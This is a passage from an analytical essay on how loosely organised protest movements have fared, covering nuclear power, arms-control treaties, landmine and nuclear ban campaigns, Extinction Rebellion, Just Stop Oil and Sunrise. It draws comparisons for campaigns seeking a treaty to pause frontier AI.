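Cancellations may even have encouraged protest. At American plants between 1960 and 1995, activists tended to protest more after a company cancelled a planned reactor, and to give up after it decided to finish one. A researcher who sees protests and cancellations in the same place could easily conclude that the protests caused the cancellations, when the reverse may be true.

Defenders of the movement reply that opponents helped to make reactors expensive. A company pays interest on its loans for as long as a plant stands unfinished or idle. If it owes $2 billion at 10% a year, a four-year delay adds more than $900 million to the debt. Opponents could therefore do serious damage even if they lost every hearing, and they did lose most of them. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) points out that by the mid-1980s no appeals court in the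 United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

Seabrook supports this reply, but people outside the direct action groups caused most of the delay. The 1977 occupation held the site for a weekend, while the finished reactor stood idle from 1986 until 1990 as officials argued over whether people could evacuate the area after an accident. Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, refused to take part in the planning. This gave its governor, Michael Dukakis, a means of delaying the licence that the protesters didn't have. At Shoreham, on Long Island, county and state officials also refused to support an evacuation plan. The utility finished that plant for about $6 billion, then agreed in 1989 to close it before it had produced any commercial power.

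Protest probably influenced some of these officials. About 18,000 people had marched at Shoreham in June 1979, and politicians could see that the plant was unpopular. But by then the accident at Three Mile Island had also frightened people who had never been to a demonstration. The argument from delay is therefore strongest for a few unfinished plants in the 1980s and much weaker for the collapse in orders, unless the lawsuits and licensing challenges of the early 1970s had already raised costs substantially. Lawyers and formal organisations brought most of those challenges.

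High costs can also stop a technology without leaving any rule behind. Most American states had no nuclear ban to repeal when electricity demand began to rise again in the 2020s, partly because of data centres. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 its owner planned to restart it, and Microsoft agreed to buy the power.

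## Have loose networks won international treaties?

One country's parliament or voters can ban reactors, but PauseAI and other groups that want to halt frontier AI seek a binding treaty, which needs many governments to agree. Since about 1980, large networks of citizens have sought treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines. Mass protest preceded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, but two governments negotiated it without the protesters. Campaigners helped shape the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. They worked through professional organisations that had government partners, and the most heavily armed states stayed out of both treaties.

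### The Nuclear Freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, urged peace groups to unite behind the demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several groups were already calling for the United States alone to stop, but Forsberg thought most Americans would support a mutual halt, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

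The US nuclear freeze campaign grew from local votes. Activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980, before the national organisers felt ready, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. In March 1981 a national conference adopted a strategy, and the campaign opened a central office in St Louis, which organisers called a "clearinghouse" because they wanted a loose network and not a chain of command. The campaign also had a national committee and a coordinator, Randy Kehler, so it was decentralised but not leaderless.

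In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear weapons freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the local votes.

None of these votes could bind the federal government, which alone can make arms agreements. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a text calling for arms reductions, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. After Republicans lost seats in the November elections, the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. Just before the vote, Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would cancel any freeze not followed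 by arms reductions within a set time, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" but refused to support it, according to the Reagan Library (1983). Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

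Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, argues that the freeze campaign lacked the hierarchy it needed to withstand the administration's attacks. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, and Peterson thinks the charge did some damage because there was no single leader to refute it. But the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee publicly contradicted Reagan, and support for a freeze averaged 72% in five polls in 1983, almost the same as in 1982.

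The larger problem was that many people who wanted a freeze did not vote on that basis. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. By then press coverage had fallen sharply, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group. Part of the campaign's demand became law in 1992, when Congress suspended nuclear tests for nine months. Later presidents extended the halt. One of the law's sponsors, Republican senator Mark Hatfield, had helped introduce the freeze resolution ten years earlier.

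### Greenham Common

The women's peace camp at Greenham Common, in southern England, comes much closer to a leaderless movement. In September 1981 a group of women walked there from Cardiff to protest against a plan to station American cruise missiles at the air base. They had intended to go home afterwards, but the march attracted little attention, so some stayed and set up a camp that lasted 19 years.

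The Greenham Common peace camp became women-only in 1982. It had no committee, membership list or official spokeswoman, and separate camps with their own habits grew up at different gates in the fence. In December of that year, about 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile perimeter. Bailiffs evicted the women many times, but the women often came back the same day, whereas Occupy's New York camp ended after its first eviction.

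The women at Greenham Common wanted the cruise missiles gone but had no treaty text to offer. They also had no negotiator, which mattered little because the British government never made them an offer. The first missiles arrived in November 1983 despite the protests, and the last left in 1991 under the INF Treaty. The campers themselves won a smaller legal victory in 1990, when the House of Lords ruled that the by-laws used to prosecute them for entering the base were invalid because they infringed local people's old rights to use the common.

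### What brought about the INF Treaty?

In 1979 NATO responded to new Soviet SS-20 missiles by deciding to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in western Europe from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union gave up all its intermediate-range missiles.

The best evidence for the protesters' influence concerns this offer. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes Reagan's later explanation that it arose from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were demonstrating. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the movement's banners. But several officials recalled that the offer's designers expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which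 would allow the deployment to go ahead. The negotiators had no fallback position.

When Reagan proposed the zero option in November 1981, the Freeze had yet to win its big votes and the Greenham camp was about ten weeks old. If protest produced the proposal, it was mainly that autumn's marches in Bonn and other European cities, which drew hundreds of thousands of people. Churches, parties and established peace organisations had done much of the organising.

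The protesters then failed to stop the deployment. The missiles arrived on schedule in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and accepted the zero option in stages. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal also limit Reagan's missile defence programme, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December. The American peace campaigner David Cortright spoke to German Greens around that time and expected them to be pleased. According to the account in The Nation, many were confused because they still thought they had lost in 1983.

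Historians disagree about why Reagan and Gorbachev reached a deal. Wittner thinks the movement limited Reagan's options and helped to convert Gorbachev, who met Western campaigners often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) instead stresses Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Peterson notes that in 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, and thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit because it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Even NuclearBan.US, a campaign group, says that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984.

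Supporters of the deployment argue instead that the Pershing IIs, which could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, gave Moscow a strong reason to bargain. On this view, if the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, NATO would have had little to trade. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846.

Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing better than protest does, because the demonstrations had peaked about four years before the treaty. His tributes to Western campaigners are weak evidence of their influence, since he had diplomatic reasons to flatter them. Protest probably did matter earlier, by pushing Reagan to make a sweeping public offer that would be embarrassing to withdraw if Moscow accepted it. But the success of that offer depended on a Soviet leader whom nobody in the movement had chosen or could have predicted.

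### The landmine campaign

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Jody Williams coordinated it, and within five years it grew to more than a thousand member organisations. It was loose in that each member ran its own campaign. But its core members, such as Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, had paid staff who had cleared minefields, treated the injured or studied the law. They also agreed on a short demand for a complete ban with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes.

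The UN talks on conventional weapons ran by consensus, so the states that used mines most could block a ban, and by 1996 the talks had produced only modest limits. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes a partnership between campaigners and a group of small and middle powers that deliberately bypassed the UN talks.

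Austria wrote the first drafts, and delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997. They could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no government had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and an easier way to leave the treaty in wartime, found too little support, and withdrew its proposals. Governments negotiated the treaty, but the ICBL attended the talks and could speak, though not vote. Its lawyers and mine specialists could comment on a draft clause the day it appeared and tell ministers what the coalition would accept. Nobody at Greenham had the authority to speak for the whole movement in this way, and few would have wanted anyone to have it.

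In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

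The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it seems to have influenced some countries outside it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used antipersonnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and did not produce new ones. This restraint has weakened. The Biden administration agreed in late 2024 to supply the mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the limits on where American forces could use them.

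Members have also begun to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and all five had left by February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. Even so, 162 countries remain bound, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, many of them in Myanmar, which never joined.

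### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) deliberately copied the landmine campaign. Doctors from an antinuclear group launched it in Australia in 2007. It had a small staff and a steering group, and by 2017 it had several hundred partner organisations in about 100 countries. Its partners could hold marches, but ICAN mainly worked to persuade diplomats. It focused on what a nuclear explosion does to people, which gave governments without nuclear weapons a reason to claim a say.

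Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Brazil, South Africa and others carried the proposal through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and all other NATO members except the Netherlands did not take part. As at Oslo, campaigners spoke in the sessions and circulated their own wording, but governments made the decisions.

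The treaty took effect in January 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 members, and another 25 countries had signed without ratifying, according to Kawasaki's newsletter *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that rejected nuclear deterrence (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Members agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

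ICAN's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as the Mine Ban Treaty did with mines. Nuclear-armed countries show little sign of this yet. The declaration expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals. The comparison with mines is also imperfect, because a country that joined the Mine Ban Treaty made its own fields safer whatever its neighbours did. A country without nuclear weapons gives up very little by renouncing them, and doing so eliminates no warheads. A treaty to pause frontier AI would have the same defect without the United States and China.

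### Inspections and exits

| Treaty | Who checks compliance | How a member can leave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Each side's inspectors, on the other's territory, until 2001 | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests | Ended in August 2019 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Members report on themselves; others can request a fact-finding mission | Six months' notice with reasons, but not during an armed conflict | In force, with 162 members after five exits |
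| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | International inspectors watch members' civil nuclear material; nobody yet has the job of verifying disarmament | Twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events, but not during an armed conflict | In force, with no nuclear-armed member |

The INF Treaty had by far the strictest checks. American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's missiles, watched them being destroyed and monitored a factory gate in each country. Soviet officers even visited Greenham. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Because each could see what the other was doing, the treaty did not depend on trust or continued protest, and it outlived both the movement and the Soviet Union.

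The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, neither side could demand a routine inspection to settle the matter. Inspections might not have saved the treaty, since the United States also disliked that it left China free to build such missiles. The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019, and because there were only two sides, the US withdrawal ended the treaty six months later. In 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying missiles of this type. The treaty had lasted 31 years and survived several changes of government, so it was durable by most standards.

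The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspectorate. The ICBL has partly filled the gap with its annual *Landmine Monitor*, which tracks stockpiles, clearance and new use in every country. Freeman thought unstructured groups would fail to do this kind of long, dull work. Publicity can shame a government that breaks the rules, but it can't force a government that feels threatened to comply.

The treaty's exit clause also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early. A country at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so it cannot abandon the ban just when mines become tempting. The five countries that left could do so legally because they were at peace, as *Landmine Monitor*'s editors explained at UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending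 the treaty instead. The other members rejected this as unlawful. Ukraine remains in the treaty, but *Landmine Monitor* has found that it uses mines.

The nuclear ban has a similar clause with a longer notice period, but no member has yet tried to use the clause. The treaty's plans for verifying disarmament are also untested. A nuclear-armed state could join before destroying its weapons if it accepted a timetable and outside checks, but members are still discussing which body would carry out those checks and how.

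## What did climate direct-action groups win, and what survived?

The climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil in Britain, and the Sunrise Movement in the United States, wanted laws that one national government could pass without waiting for a treaty. Each group's government adopted a weaker version of something the group had asked for. The most durable of these rules, Britain's target of net-zero emissions by 2050, came from a process that began before Extinction Rebellion launched. Congress has cut back the American climate law that Sunrise helped bring about, and Britain's ban on new oil and gas exploration licences is still only a bill. The restrictions on protest that Parliament passed in response to the British groups have lasted better than most of the groups' gains.

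### Delegated roles in Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion launched in London in October 2018. It demanded that the government declare a climate emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and be led by the decisions of a citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot.

Extinction Rebellion UK organised itself without relying on mass meetings. Its *The Self-Organising System of XR UK* (2019) sets out a method meant to draw on the whole group's wisdom when necessary and let people act quickly the rest of the time. The basic unit is the circle, a team with a written mandate. According to *Terms and Definitions in the Self-Organising System*, a circle can pass some of its power to a role, which one member holds for a fixed term. For example, a press circle might appoint a member to handle broadcasters, and that person could accept an interview without calling a meeting.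 *What is the Self-Organising System?* explains that role-holders have full authority within their mandate but must first seek input from people with relevant experience and people the decision affects. They must listen to objections, but objections don't block the decision.

Extinction Rebellion UK's mandate system is close to the remedy Freeman proposed for hidden leadership. The group justifies it partly by citing research on earlier civil disobedience, which it takes to show that successful movements were highly organised and kept their infrastructure going under pressure. But mandates only settle who does which job inside the organisation, and local groups did not need one to protest under Extinction Rebellion's name.

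### Three responses to the April 2019 blockades

On 15 April 2019 protesters blocked Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus, Marble Arch and the roads around Parliament Square. They held some of these sites for more than a week, and police made over 1,100 arrests. On 30 April a delegation met the environment secretary, Michael Gove, who made no commitment on the group's demands. Within about two months, Parliament had taken three steps that resembled those demands.

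The House of Commons declared an environment and climate emergency on 1 May, when it approved a Labour motion without a vote. The motion had no legal force, but it met Extinction Rebellion's first demand almost word for word, less than a week after the group's blockades ended. Extinction Rebellion probably deserves more credit for this than for anything else it sought. Months of school strikes had also helped, as had emergency declarations by Bristol's council in November 2018 and by the Scottish and Welsh governments in the last days of April.

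The net-zero law is binding, but its origins predate Extinction Rebellion. The Climate Change Act 2008 already required Britain to cut emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. In October 2018, after a UN scientific report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, ministers asked their statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to tighten the target. Extinction Rebellion launched about two weeks later. On 2 May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and by the end of June Parliament had raised the Act's target from 80% to 100%.

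The blockades can hardly explain the committee's advice, which rested on months of analysis. They may partly explain how quickly the government acted on it, because after April few politicians wanted to be seen opposing the change. Theresa May was also about to leave office and wanted a legacy. Extinction Rebellion rejected the 2050 date as far too late.

The target has since worked as an enforceable rule. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its climate targets unlawful, in cases brought by three staff-led groups: Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project. The target also survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. The next election poses a greater threat, because the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the whole Climate Change Act.

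Parliament's third step was Climate Assembly UK, which six Commons committees announced in June 2019. Its 108 members, selected to reflect the population, met over six weekends in early 2020. The blockades plausibly helped to bring the assembly about, although Commons committees had already used a citizens' assembly on social care in 2018. It differed significantly from Extinction Rebellion's demand because the committees asked members how to reach net zero by 2050, which ruled out discussing the group's 2025 target, and because ministers had no duty to follow the recommendations. For example, members strongly supported a tax that rises with how often and how far people fly, but the government did not adopt it.

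### The Tube action and the turn from disruption

In October 2019 Extinction Rebellion held a second round of protests in London. During the morning rush hour on 17 October, a few activists disrupted trains in the east of the city. At Canning Town station two men climbed onto the roof of an Underground train, and angry commuters dragged them down. Many people inside and outside the movement asked why a climate group would stop electric public transport.

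In an internal poll before the action, more than 70% of respondents opposed disrupting the Tube in any way. Under consensus rules, far less opposition would have blocked the proposal. But the small group planning the action did not need approval from any meeting. Other members could criticise the plan and decline to take part, and some did.

Affinity groups usually handle disagreement by letting members who dislike an action stay at home, which works if only the people who act bear the consequences. In this case, newspapers and commuters blamed Extinction Rebellion as a whole, including the large majority who had opposed the action. Extinction Rebellion had nobody who could forbid a protest, just as the occupiers of Gezi Park had nobody who could accept an offer. A stronger centre might not have kept two determined men off a train, but it could have told them beforehand that they would not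 be acting in the group's name.

In its New Year statement for 2023, headed "We Quit", Extinction Rebellion said it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. That April it held four days of legal protest around Parliament, called "The Big One", with about 200 other organisations. It had hoped for 100,000 people, and organisers estimated that about 60,000 came. The government did not respond by the group's deadline for opening talks.

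So a decentralised movement can drop its original tactic, contrary to what Tufekci's idea of tactical freeze would suggest. The central teams could not bind local groups, but they could make the change because they planned the large national events. By 2023, people who wanted more disruption could also join other groups. The change was not permanent, and in June 2024 members blocked the gates of Farnborough Airport, which serves private jets.

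### Just Stop Oil's single demand

Just Stop Oil emerged in February 2022 as a youth-led offshoot of Extinction Rebellion and other groups, according to The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped*. Its supporters blocked oil terminals and motorways, threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and sprayed orange powder paint on Stonehenge. A small core team planned the campaigns and recruited volunteers for particular actions, so the group was more centralised than Extinction Rebellion. It also asked for much less, only that the government stop licensing and approving new oil, gas and coal projects in the United Kingdom.

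Labour, then in opposition, committed in 2023 to a similar policy, and its 2024 manifesto promised not to issue licences to explore new fields. Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2025), in an updated entry, records that no new exploration licence had been issued under Labour by 21 October 2026. When Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end direct action, it said its first demand was "now government policy". In the full statement, in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. Supporters held a last protest in Parliament Square on 26 April.

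Unlike Occupy, Just Stop Oil had a single demand that a party could adopt without meeting the protesters, and anyone could check whether it had. But there are good reasons to doubt that the group caused Labour's policy. In May 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a route to net zero that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Later that year, Labour opposed Cambo, a proposed field near Shetland. Both events came before Just Stop Oil existed. Keir Starmer, Labour's leader, repeatedly condemned the group's methods, and the Conservatives attacked Labour for taking money from a businessman who had also funded it. The protests kept North Sea oil in the news, which may have made the promise harder to drop, but they also gave Labour a reason to distance itself from the group.

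Just Stop Oil's account of why it stopped is also open to question. In Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest*, Oscar Berglund, a lecturer in public policy, suggested that stronger policing and the public's view of the group might have mattered more than its stated reason. He put broad support for the group at about 17% of the population.

### What the licensing policy covers in 2026

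Labour's promise is narrower than Just Stop Oil's demand because a ban on exploration licences does not stop new fields in areas that companies already hold. A licence gives a company the right to look for oil or gas in an area, but the company needs a separate consent to develop any field it finds.

The previous government approved the Jackdaw gasfield and then, in 2023, Rosebank, Britain's largest undeveloped oilfield. Greenpeace and Uplift, both staff-led campaign groups, challenged the approvals in court. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session ruled both unlawful because the environmental assessments had left out the emissions from burning the fuel (Grenada Chronicle, *Why is the UK delaying a decision on Rosebank oil until 2027?*, 2026). The ruling covered the approvals for these two fields, whose owners already had licences, although Just Stop Oil claimed in its closing statement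 that the courts had "ruled new oil and gas licences unlawful" (Morning Star, *Just Stop Oil to 'hang up the high vis'*). The owners could apply again with fuller assessments, and they did.

The government approved Jackdaw in October 2026. It has not decided on Rosebank, and the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, has privately signalled that she will not decide before Christmas. Nearly 100 Labour MPs want her to refuse, while unions, the industry and other Labour MPs want her to approve it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, says a decision will come "soon", according to Politics Home's *Government Taking "Extra Time" To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026). MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026) notes that the lawsuits delayed the field, but Rosebank's minority owner still hoped in November to produce oil in the first half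 of 2027.

On 4 November 2026 the government introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which would write the promised licensing ban into law by ending licences to explore new fields. The bill would also create "Transitional Energy Certificates" for more production in areas that companies have already explored. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026), these could unlock about 60 million barrels of oil. The decision on the Rosebank field alone involves five to eight times that volume, an estimated 300 to 500 million barrels of oil and gas.

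The bill passed its second reading, the first Commons vote on its principles, by 250 to 84 on 3 December, according to Ayes and Noes' *Energy Independence Bill be read a second time* (2026). It must still pass its remaining Commons stages and then the House of Lords. Until it does, the ban exists only because ministers choose not to issue licences. They kept to that choice after Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, but the same party stayed in power.

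A change of governing party would probably end the ban. In March 2026 the Conservatives moved a Commons motion to lift it and approve both fields (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May MPs rejected a similar Conservative amendment by 323 votes to 108 (STV News, *MPs reject Tory bid to approve drilling at North Sea oil fields*). All 77 Conservatives and all seven Scottish National Party MPs who voted on the second reading opposed the bill. Once the ban is enacted, a new government would need another Act to remove it, which would take time but require only a majority. Just Stop Oil's claim to have kept 4.4 billion barrels in the ground is therefore true only if companies would have found and extracted that oil and no later government lets them do so.

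### Prison terms and protest laws

Parliament meanwhile made protest riskier. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act became law in April 2022, when Just Stop Oil was about two months old. Ministers had drafted it with Extinction Rebellion's blockades and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 in mind. Blocking a road, previously punishable only by a fine, could now lead to prison. The Act also gave the police more power to set conditions on noisy or disruptive demonstrations, and replaced the common-law offence of public nuisance with a statutory one carrying a maximum sentence of ten years.

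The Public Order Act 2023 went further. The government had tried to add many of its measures to the earlier bill after Insulate Britain, another offshoot of Extinction Rebellion, blocked motorways in 2021, but the House of Lords rejected them. The Act made it a crime to "lock on", or attach oneself to a person, an object or the ground in a way that causes serious disruption, and to interfere with roads, railways and other key infrastructure. It also lets courts issue orders that restrict where repeat protesters go and whom they meet.

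The longest sentences were for public nuisance. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil supporters climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic over four days. In July 2024 a judge jailed five people for conspiring to cause the disruption. Roger Hallam, a founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, got five years, and the others got four years each. The main evidence was an online call to recruit volunteers. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal shortened all five sentences, reducing Hallam's to four years. It considered 16 activists' cases together and, according to a Morning Star headline, cut six years from a total of 41.

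These cases lend some support to the argument for having no leaders. The people who planned and recruited received longer sentences than many of those who climbed the gantries. Identifiable organisers give prosecutors someone to charge with conspiracy, though they also give ministers someone to talk to. But informal planners can be charged too, because a court needs evidence of an agreement, whether or not anyone held a formal role.

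The protest laws are at the top of the ladder of success. Police and courts enforce them, and they have outlasted Just Stop Oil. Labour kept both Acts after taking office in 2024, and in 2025 it introduced a bill with further restrictions, including limits on face coverings at some protests. The only important part to fail was a 2023 regulation that defined "serious disruption" as anything "more than minor". The home secretary made it through secondary legislation, which Parliament cannot amend. The civil liberties group Liberty challenged it, the High Court quashed it in 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling a year later.

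### Sunrise and the momentum model

Twelve young people founded the Sunrise Movement in 2017. Two of them, Jaye and Lawrence, describe how it worked in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* (2022). The founders had trained at Momentum, an institute that activists set up in 2014, with movements such as Occupy in mind, to help mass protest last beyond its usual six months of boom and bust.

In the momentum model, a movement's founders agree on its story, strategy and principles before they recruit widely. New people learn these at a training and can then form a local group, which Sunrise called a hub, and act on their own initiative. Under Sunrise's principles, any three people could act in its name, and they were expected to ask others for advice but did not need permission. The training was supposed to replace a chain of command, because hubs that had learned the same strategy would mostly make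 compatible choices. Occupy had no agreed strategy to teach, so it could not have used this approach.

Sunrise also had a national staff, who used "distributed organising": they drew up a plan, and volunteers anywhere took on pieces of it, such as phoning voters or holding a rally on a given day. This made Sunrise a mixture of a federation and a staff-led group. The tactic of "birddogging", or confronting a politician in person while a friend films it, spread well because it needed few people and little training.

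On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House of Representatives, 200 Sunrise activists sat in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's House leader. They were nearly all of Sunrise's active leadership. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat, joined them. They called for a Green New Deal, a programme of public spending to cut emissions and create jobs. More than 100 local actions followed a week later, and 1,500 people joined another round of sit-ins in December. Sunrise grew from perhaps 20 hubs before the first sit-in to hundreds by the following spring.

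Congress never passed the Green New Deal. Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced it in February 2019 as a non-binding resolution, and the Senate blocked it the next month by 57 votes to none, with most Democrats voting "present" in protest at how Republicans had rushed it to the floor. But 20 of the 25 Democrats running for president endorsed its main policies, according to Jaye and Lawrence.

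### From the Green New Deal to the Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, was the largest climate law the United States had passed. It offered an estimated $370 billion over ten years, mostly as tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories.

Sunrise's influence on the law came early. It helped make climate change a priority for Democrats in 2019. In 2020 its executive director, Varshini Prakash, sat on a panel that Biden and Bernie Sanders set up to agree on a joint climate policy, and Biden then adopted a more ambitious plan than his original one. Sunrise had a leader who could represent it on the panel, which Occupy Wall Street had lacked.

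Sunrise had much less influence over the final text. The Senate was evenly divided, so any one Democrat could block a bill. Joe Manchin of West Virginia rejected Biden's larger bill in December 2021, then negotiated the smaller one in private with the Senate majority leader. That bill left out the Civilian Climate Corps, a jobs programme that Sunrise had campaigned for, and required the government to keep offering land and sea for oil and gas drilling. Biden later created a small climate corps without Congress, and Trump abolished it on his first day back in office.

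Congress cut the Act itself on 4 July 2025, when Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

| Part of the Inflation Reduction Act | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended after 30 September 2025 |
| Credits for home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended after 31 December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 |
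| Credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power | Kept into the 2030s, with new limits on Chinese involvement |
| Fee on methane leaks from oil and gas | Postponed until 2034 |

The Senate had passed the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, and it passed the cuts by the same margin. Both bills used a budget procedure that avoids the usual need for 60 votes. The procedure made the law possible but also let the next majority dismantle it alone. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans publicly defended the energy credits, some of which supported factories in their districts, but nearly all 21 later voted for the cuts.

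### What Sunrise's founders thought went wrong

Jaye and Lawrence published their criticism in March 2022, when Biden's larger bill had stalled and the Inflation Reduction Act did not yet exist. They thought Sunrise's central weakness was that it had no lasting way to organise large numbers of people locally. Momentum had promised to combine mass protest with the patient methods of trade unions and community groups, but its trainings taught little about those methods. Sunrise repeated a cycle of "Act, Recruit, Train", in which it held a striking protest, recruited the people who were drawn in, and trained them to hold more protests. The criticism is close to Han's distinction between mobilising and organising. Growth was fast but shallow, and many hubs never reached far beyond college-educated, mostly white activists.

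Sunrise's founders had foreseen the problem. At a meeting in August 2019, they considered a wave of local Green New Deal campaigns, which might have given hubs deeper roots, but decided to stay with the federal campaign and build towards a huge youth strike after the 2020 election. By the end of March 2020, Sanders was losing the Democratic nomination, the pandemic had made mass gatherings impossible, and Sunrise had no other plan.

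Sunrise's structure made this kind of mistake harder to correct. Leaving the main decisions to a small group had avoided Occupy's paralysis, but it caused problems when members disagreed with those decisions. Hubs could choose their own protests but had no vote on national strategy, and by late 2019 some were tired of repeatedly pressing the same member of Congress. Convergence's *Understanding Sunrise, Part 3* describes what followed as a structural crisis and explores ways to make such organisations more democratic.

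Sunrise later rewrote its strategy with more involvement from its members, under the name Sunrise 2.0. In 2023 it began a campaign for a Green New Deal for Schools, in which students made demands of their own school districts. This was much closer to the local work that the founders had set aside in 2019. More local organizing probably would not have saved the tax credits, since even companies with factories and jobs at stake could not save most of them.

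### Demands and results

| Group | Demand | Structure | Result | What remained by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion | Declare an emergency; net zero by 2025; a citizens' assembly to lead policy | Federation with delegated roles; local groups free to act | Emergency motion; net zero by 2050, already under consideration; an advisory assembly | The 2050 target, which the Conservatives promise to repeal; the protest law of 2022 |
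| Just Stop Oil | No new oil, gas or coal projects | Small core team with volunteers | Labour stopped issuing exploration licences, for reasons that partly predate the group | A bill to make the ban law; Jackdaw approved and Rosebank undecided; the protest law of 2023 |
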